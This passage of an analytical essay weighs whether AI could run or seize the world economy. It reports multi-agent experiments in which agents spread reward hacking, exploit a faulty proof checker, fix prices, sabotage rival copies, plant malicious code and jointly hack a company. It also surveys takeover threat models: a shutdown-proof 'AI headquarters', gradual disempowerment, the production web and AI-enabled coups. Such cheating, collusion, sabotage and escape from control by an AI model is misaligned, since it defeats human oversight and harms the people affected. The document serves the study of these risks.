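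In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. So neither the strength of a team's model nor the team's results on the other task predicted how it would behave. All the models were versions of Claude, and the two goals always conflicted. If the goals had been compatible, the team might have met both.

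This is close to Williamson's control loss. The manager had both goals, but some of the concern for patients was lost in the single layer between the manager and the programmers. One safety lead can inspect the work of eight programmers, but a planner with millions of firms would need many such leads and would have to decide in advance which goals to protect.

### One agent for everyone or one each

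Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people but share a scarce resource, in 77 scenarios with 4 to 52 agents. They compared a single agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one per person, that could talk to each other. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a share of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, the best outcome means booking every urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for anyone who had to move.

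| Shared resource | People served | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 4 to 16 | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic calendar | 17 to 52 | 84% | 71% |
| Queue for a software release | 4 | 92% | 81% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

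The teams failed in different ways. With the shared computing budget, many agents never did anything, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When Opus 5's team failed to book an urgent patient at the clinic, at least one agent usually had all the facts about that patient. With the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it.

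Simple changes often fixed these problems. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the rule. Better instructions raised the clinic team's result from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. With the computing budget, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value also let teams serving four or eight people beat the single agent, but not teams serving sixteen.

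These results favour central control, at least on this scale, since one agent that knew everybody's needs usually made better use of a shared resource than several agents that bargained with each other. But the central agent could easily keep track of requests from a few dozen people. It also got only 64% of the possible value from the computing budget, and Sonnet 5 got 32%. Hayek's argument concerns knowledge that is too scattered to collect, whereas here the users told the agent what they wanted.

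### How cheating spreads

Copies can also learn bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write short programs, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could report the fault or break the rules by writing code that produced the answer needed to pass.

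When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the rejected cheat still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and 64 others to submit honest work. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

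These numbers don't apply to every group of agents. All the network agents used one small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and none of them cheated on the second problem they received. In the smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A planner that used one model everywhere might therefore have no problem with cheating, or have one in every firm at once.

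A similar outbreak happened without a planted cheater when Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. Other agents audited the fakes, refused to take part and filed complaints. Nobody was reading the complaints, according to a summary of *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The agents split into opposing camps even though they were all copies of one model with the same task.

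### Simulated markets

Agents that trade with one another may also stop competing. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight sellers, each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

Such agreements can break down between different models. Andon Labs let Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two results are consistent with the worry that AIs of the same kind could fix prices more easily than a mixed group, though three rivals in one simulation are weak evidence.

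In Magentic Marketplace, which Gagan Bansal and colleagues built in 2025, buyers' AI agents search for businesses, whose own AI agents send them offers. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Newer models may have less of this bias. But the study shows that a market of AIs can also waste information, so a central planner would be competing with an imperfect market.

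### Whether copies act as one agent

Sharing a model does not give agents the same goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies assumed the others were hostile, shut down their work and planted malicious code disguised as someone else's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of these conflicts ended by force or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one copy had locked the others out first.

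Copies with the same goal don't always share what they know, either. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of cases, and groups using the other models in only 17 to 36%. The agents could talk freely but communicated badly. Theorems about agents that pool everything they observe may therefore overstate how well teams of copies perform.

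Copies that receive the same information can behave too similarly. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their part of the project. In another test, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared queue, which accepted 117. Human employees would have made more varied mistakes. A planner could give its copies different instructions. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could finish all their jobs only if they divided themselves between two options. When each agent received a different random number, nine of the 24 groups managed this.

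Several of the failures resemble control loss in human firms, where employees also ignore problems outside their own department, stay quiet in big groups, and fail to mention what only they know. Stronger models are much better at combining their work, settling conflicts and sharing private facts. But the safety gap between teams and single agents has not shrunk in the same way, and on the sepsis task it was largest for the strongest model. So we can't assume that better models will fix every problem, although reorganising the team may fix some of the rest.

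Copies that do poorly in these tests may still be able to coordinate when it matters. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a group of OpenAI agents secretly worked together to hack another company. Harmful coordination may need far less skill than running a business, because the agents need to succeed only once.

### From a few hundred agents to a world economy

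The largest connected groups in these experiments had 256 agents, while the world has at least 100 million formal firms. Those agents solved programming problems for a few rounds and didn't have to manage factories, lawsuits or customer complaints. Luna's budget was $100,000, and the world economy produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year. None of the experiments show whether the failures would level off or keep growing at the scale of the world economy.

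Most of the business experiments also tested how well an agent directs a business, often in the hardest case, where it starts a company from nothing. A planner that wanted power would more likely take over working firms and direct those. The closest test of this so far is Claudius's chief executive, which supervised only a small vending business with machines in three cities.

A better experiment would use a chain of a few hundred similar shops that already make money. The researchers would leave a third of them alone, let an AI set targets and budgets for the human managers in another third, and let it make the daily decisions in the rest. They would vary how many shops each AI controlled and compare profits after a year. If profit per shop did not fall as an AI controlled more shops, that would be good evidence that control loss is small. They should also reward some managers for sending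 false reports, to see whether the AI noticed.

A simulation could test more layers. The agent at the top would give an instruction that the agents at the bottom would lose something by following, and the researchers would measure how many obeyed with two, three or four layers in between. The measured rate would replace the 90% per layer assumed in the earlier examples. Running Opus 5 teams once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* used about 3.4 billion tokens. At a similar rate per agent, a run with 10,000 agents might use about 30 billion, which a large AI company could easily afford. That is still only one agent for every 10,000 formal firms, so how the results changed as the groups grew would be more informative than the result at any one size.

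## Arguments over whether an AI takeover needs such control

An AI might not need to direct all the world's businesses to take over. The French state does not decide how many croissants each bakery makes, but it can tax a bakery, inspect it and close it down. An AI with similar powers over the whole world would have taken over by most people's standards. A proof that no agent could coherently direct every business would not show that an AI couldn't gain those powers. How much the proof would rule out depends on what the AI has to run for itself, both before and after it gains power.

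### Outnumbering people without running their businesses

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He bases his numbers on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing used for training could run a single copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money and rent more computers.

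Because people could still switch off the servers, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown, perhaps with help from human allies. From there they could build up enough strength to overpower everyone else. The AIs would have to acquire a few sites and direct the work there, but they would not have to run the world's dairies and cement works, so the proof would not rule out this kind of takeover.

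But the AIs would have to manage themselves. One critic of the scenario notes that a manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage because they all do much the same thing, but a thousand office workers are harder because they have to do their tasks in the right order without getting in one another's way. Turning the AIs' research into new products might also take years, because products need prototypes, trials and approval from regulators. By then, rivals would probably have human-level AI too.

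The experiments with teams of AI agents support this criticism, since even nine copies of one model often did worse together than a single copy. However, even if 99% of the copies in Karnofsky's scenario achieved nothing, the other 3 million would outnumber Google's staff more than ten to one. The critic also accepts that a takeover could happen without such huge numbers, and expects rivalry between countries to matter more. Governments racing to develop AI might build secure research sites with their own power supplies, which could later serve as a headquarters for the AIs inside.

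### Rationing and delegation

An AI that needed other firms to cooperate could ration something they can't do without, as the US government did with three metals under the Controlled Materials Plan. Today that might be computing or electricity. The AI would need to acquire the main suppliers, and could then influence their customers. The intractability argument hardly applies, because a rough allocation would be enough and customers would work out for themselves how to adapt. But customers would also look for substitutes or build their own supply, so the method would work only while the input stayed scarce.

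People may also come to depend on AI itself. *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks by the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), compares this with ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and protect the trees. If people needed AI to survive, they might find it very hard to switch the AI off, even after it began to harm them.

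An AI could also delegate, either by leaving managers in place, as most conquerors did, or by giving other AIs whole industries to run, with a goal and a budget. Delegating is still a form of steering, and the main risk to the AI is that its delegates will pursue their own goals. Many people hope that a world with many separate AIs would be safer because each might pursue its own goals. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs collectively had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate. Whether they would cooperate is uncertain, since copies of the same model have sabotaged one another's work in experiments.

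### Whether greater intelligence wins long contests

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman question whether an AI could out-plan people. They divide tasks by how soon anyone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can be sure whether a company's ten-year strategy is good until most of the ten years have passed. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at tasks with quick results, but they think extra intelligence helps much less with long-term ones, because small unforeseen events can change the outcome.

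In weather forecasting, for example, a large computer model easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather. But for a particular day six months ahead, the model does hardly better than the seasonal average, and a computer a thousand times faster would not help much.

On this view, the relevant contest is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and a company run entirely by AI. The fully AI-run company would have little advantage if intelligence adds little to long-range strategy. Its board would also have to trust a plan that nobody could check or explain until it had worked.

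Barak and Edelman add that long-range strategy is hard to teach an AI through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at the end of a series of actions. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts at a ten-step task succeed. Only 0.6% of attempts at a hundred-step task do, so on the longer task the AI rarely gets a reward to learn from.

Their evidence about people is weaker. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that leadership depends less on the kind of ability in which AI will excel. But chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only about 0.4 above average, so leaders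 of bigger companies did tend to score higher. The data also cover only the human range of ability, and no chief executive can read every report the company produces.

The AI agents' poor results in the business experiments fit their view better, but chaos may not be the reason. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that agents did worse on long projects partly because they learned poorly on the job and had inflexible memories. Developers may fix those faults, but they can't make the world more predictable.

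If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI would be unlikely to win through an intricate plan that took years. This limit on planning is a more serious obstacle to takeover than NP-hardness, because it applies to gaining control as well as using it. But a takeover might not need such a plan. Conquerors such as Cortés mostly exploited openings as they appeared. An AI might also gain a few decisive assets through engineering or hacking, which are among the fields where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest.

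Barak and Edelman answer that the defenders would have equally good AIs for these short tasks. They argue that an AI with only short-term goals can't have the goal of taking over the world, so it wouldn't have that reason to turn on its users. Karnofsky, by contrast, imagines that most of the AIs people turned to for help would be cooperating with the attackers. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore a good reason to build AIs that do only short tasks, but it is less reassuring when companies already leave agents to run shops for months.

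### Losing control without a takeover plan

Barak and Edelman's argument does not apply if people lose control without anybody planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so firms have to attract workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments would have much less reason to look after people, even if every AI did what its user asked.

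Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, who tend to have less say in politics. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position, and it might also have automated police that never refused an order. It could use those taxes to pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

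People might not notice their loss of control over the economy for a long time. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people direct fell from all of it to a tenth, they could buy as much as before but would no longer decide how the other nine-tenths is used. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy, people could struggle to afford necessities even though the world was extremely rich.

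Critch and Russell describe a more specific scenario, the "production web". Companies adopt AI management tools because the tools work. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they prefer to trade with one another, and companies that insist on keeping human workers go out of business. Eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. They no longer need human workers or customers, and they start to use up farmland and drinking water. By this time people rely on these companies for basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut them down.

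Critch's earlier version of the story, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), stresses that no single person or AI causes the disaster. A small real example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off American shares within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

In the production web, each AI directs only its own company, and the companies coordinate by trading. The intractability argument therefore does not rule out this scenario. If Hayek was right that markets use scattered knowledge better than any planner can, the web would work better than a single AI planner.

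One objection is that the companies have owners. If the AIs obey the shareholders, the shareholders can tell the AIs to protect farmland and pay dividends that people can live on. This need not cost much. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year, while another of the same initial size spends 1% of its profits on people and grows by 19.8%. After 50 years, the first company is about 9% larger.

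In a debate about the story, Critch replied that boards would stop checking their AIs' decisions because the checks slowed their companies down. Oversight could reduce a company's growth far more than dividends do. If it cut annual growth from 20% to 10%, a company without it would be about 78 times as large after 50 years. Each board might want every company to slow down but be unwilling to go first.

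So the danger depends largely on how much human oversight slows a company and whether governments can require that oversight everywhere. Critch and Russell favour regulation and cite American food and drug safety rules as a precedent. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### What an AI would have to keep running

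An AI that leaves people at work can leave most of the economy to them. If it killed or displaced them, it would have to run everything it needed itself. AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. The best AI chips last only about five to seven years. If an AI's chips lasted six years and were evenly spread in age, it would lose a sixth of them every year. The power grid would fail much sooner than the chips, because power plants need constant attention.

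Replacing the chips would be very hard. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could survive without people. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI in that position would run out of working chips long before it made new ones, unless it learned much faster than people do.

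Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, writing in Scientific American (2025), lists the ability to carry on without human support among four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

An AI could avoid this danger by practising first. AI Impacts thinks people would find it easier to notice an AI making its own chips and running its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. That would be true of a secret project, but companies may well do the work openly. Cotra expects chipmakers to train AIs on what their engineers know because automation would be profitable, so the AI's practice would look like normal business.

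The AI would have to keep only part of the economy going. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Thirty million would be under 1% of the world's workers. The AI could do without fashion, tourism and most shops, but it would need mines, power stations, transport and chip factories, and any people who remained would need food and medicine.

This would be a much smaller planning problem than running every business, but it would include some of the hardest parts. The Soviet state directed far more than 30 million workers, yet its chip industry fell years behind the West despite copying Western designs. Cutting the workforce to 1% would do little to reduce control loss, because it would remove only two of the ten layers in the earlier example of a world-sized firm. The work is also widely scattered. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person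 for some task, that person has to be in Chile.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AIs will be able to maintain themselves and grow without people. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding robots back, and that better AI will make them useful. Lee gives more weight to robots' clumsy hands and frequent breakdowns. He expects specialised machines to do 99% of many jobs for a long time, with a person still needed for the rest.

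Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI could wait after taking over, because people who lose control will probably not regain it. Cotra likewise thinks an AI could plausibly hold power while people still did essential physical work. Dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone soon after taking over, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take over at all.

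During the wait, the AI could steer the firms it needed and let the staff use their own knowledge. The workers would have some leverage, because a long strike by chip engineers or power workers could be fatal to the AI. But strikers also need food and electricity, and even with government pay, the Ruhr strikers of 1923 held out for only months.

Lee also describes a society in which one AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The intractability argument applies fully to this scenario, because the AI would have to plan each person's work and notice every mistake. It would have little reason to direct workers this closely if they already knew their jobs.

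The number of people an AI needs also affects how it could get their help. Tens of millions of workers could refuse, or at least work badly. Cotra warns that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, they might get by with a small number of willing or coerced people. She would like researchers to map the whole process of making and powering AI, count the people it depends on, and track how the number changes. That count would be a better guide to the danger than any theorem about optimal plans.

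### Power for a small group of people

People could also use AI to take power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups* argues that this is most likely to come from the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and that it could happen even in established democracies. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, as Vichy did when it stopped the large-scale arrests of Jews in 1942. A ruler whose AIs could do those jobs would need the consent of far fewer people.

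Such a group would have to gain control of a government or a leading AI developer, and it could then steer the rest of the economy. The intractability argument barely affects this scenario, because a group that owned most of the world's AI labour could live off the income, much as the rulers of some oil states live off oil revenue, and buy whatever else it wanted. It would have more reason than an AI to leave ordinary businesses alone, because its members would want good food, doctors and new products.

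The group might have more trouble controlling its own AIs. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make it much easier for AIs to seize power for themselves. The group would have to trust its AIs with the takeover, and it would struggle to find people to oversee them because most people would oppose the coup.
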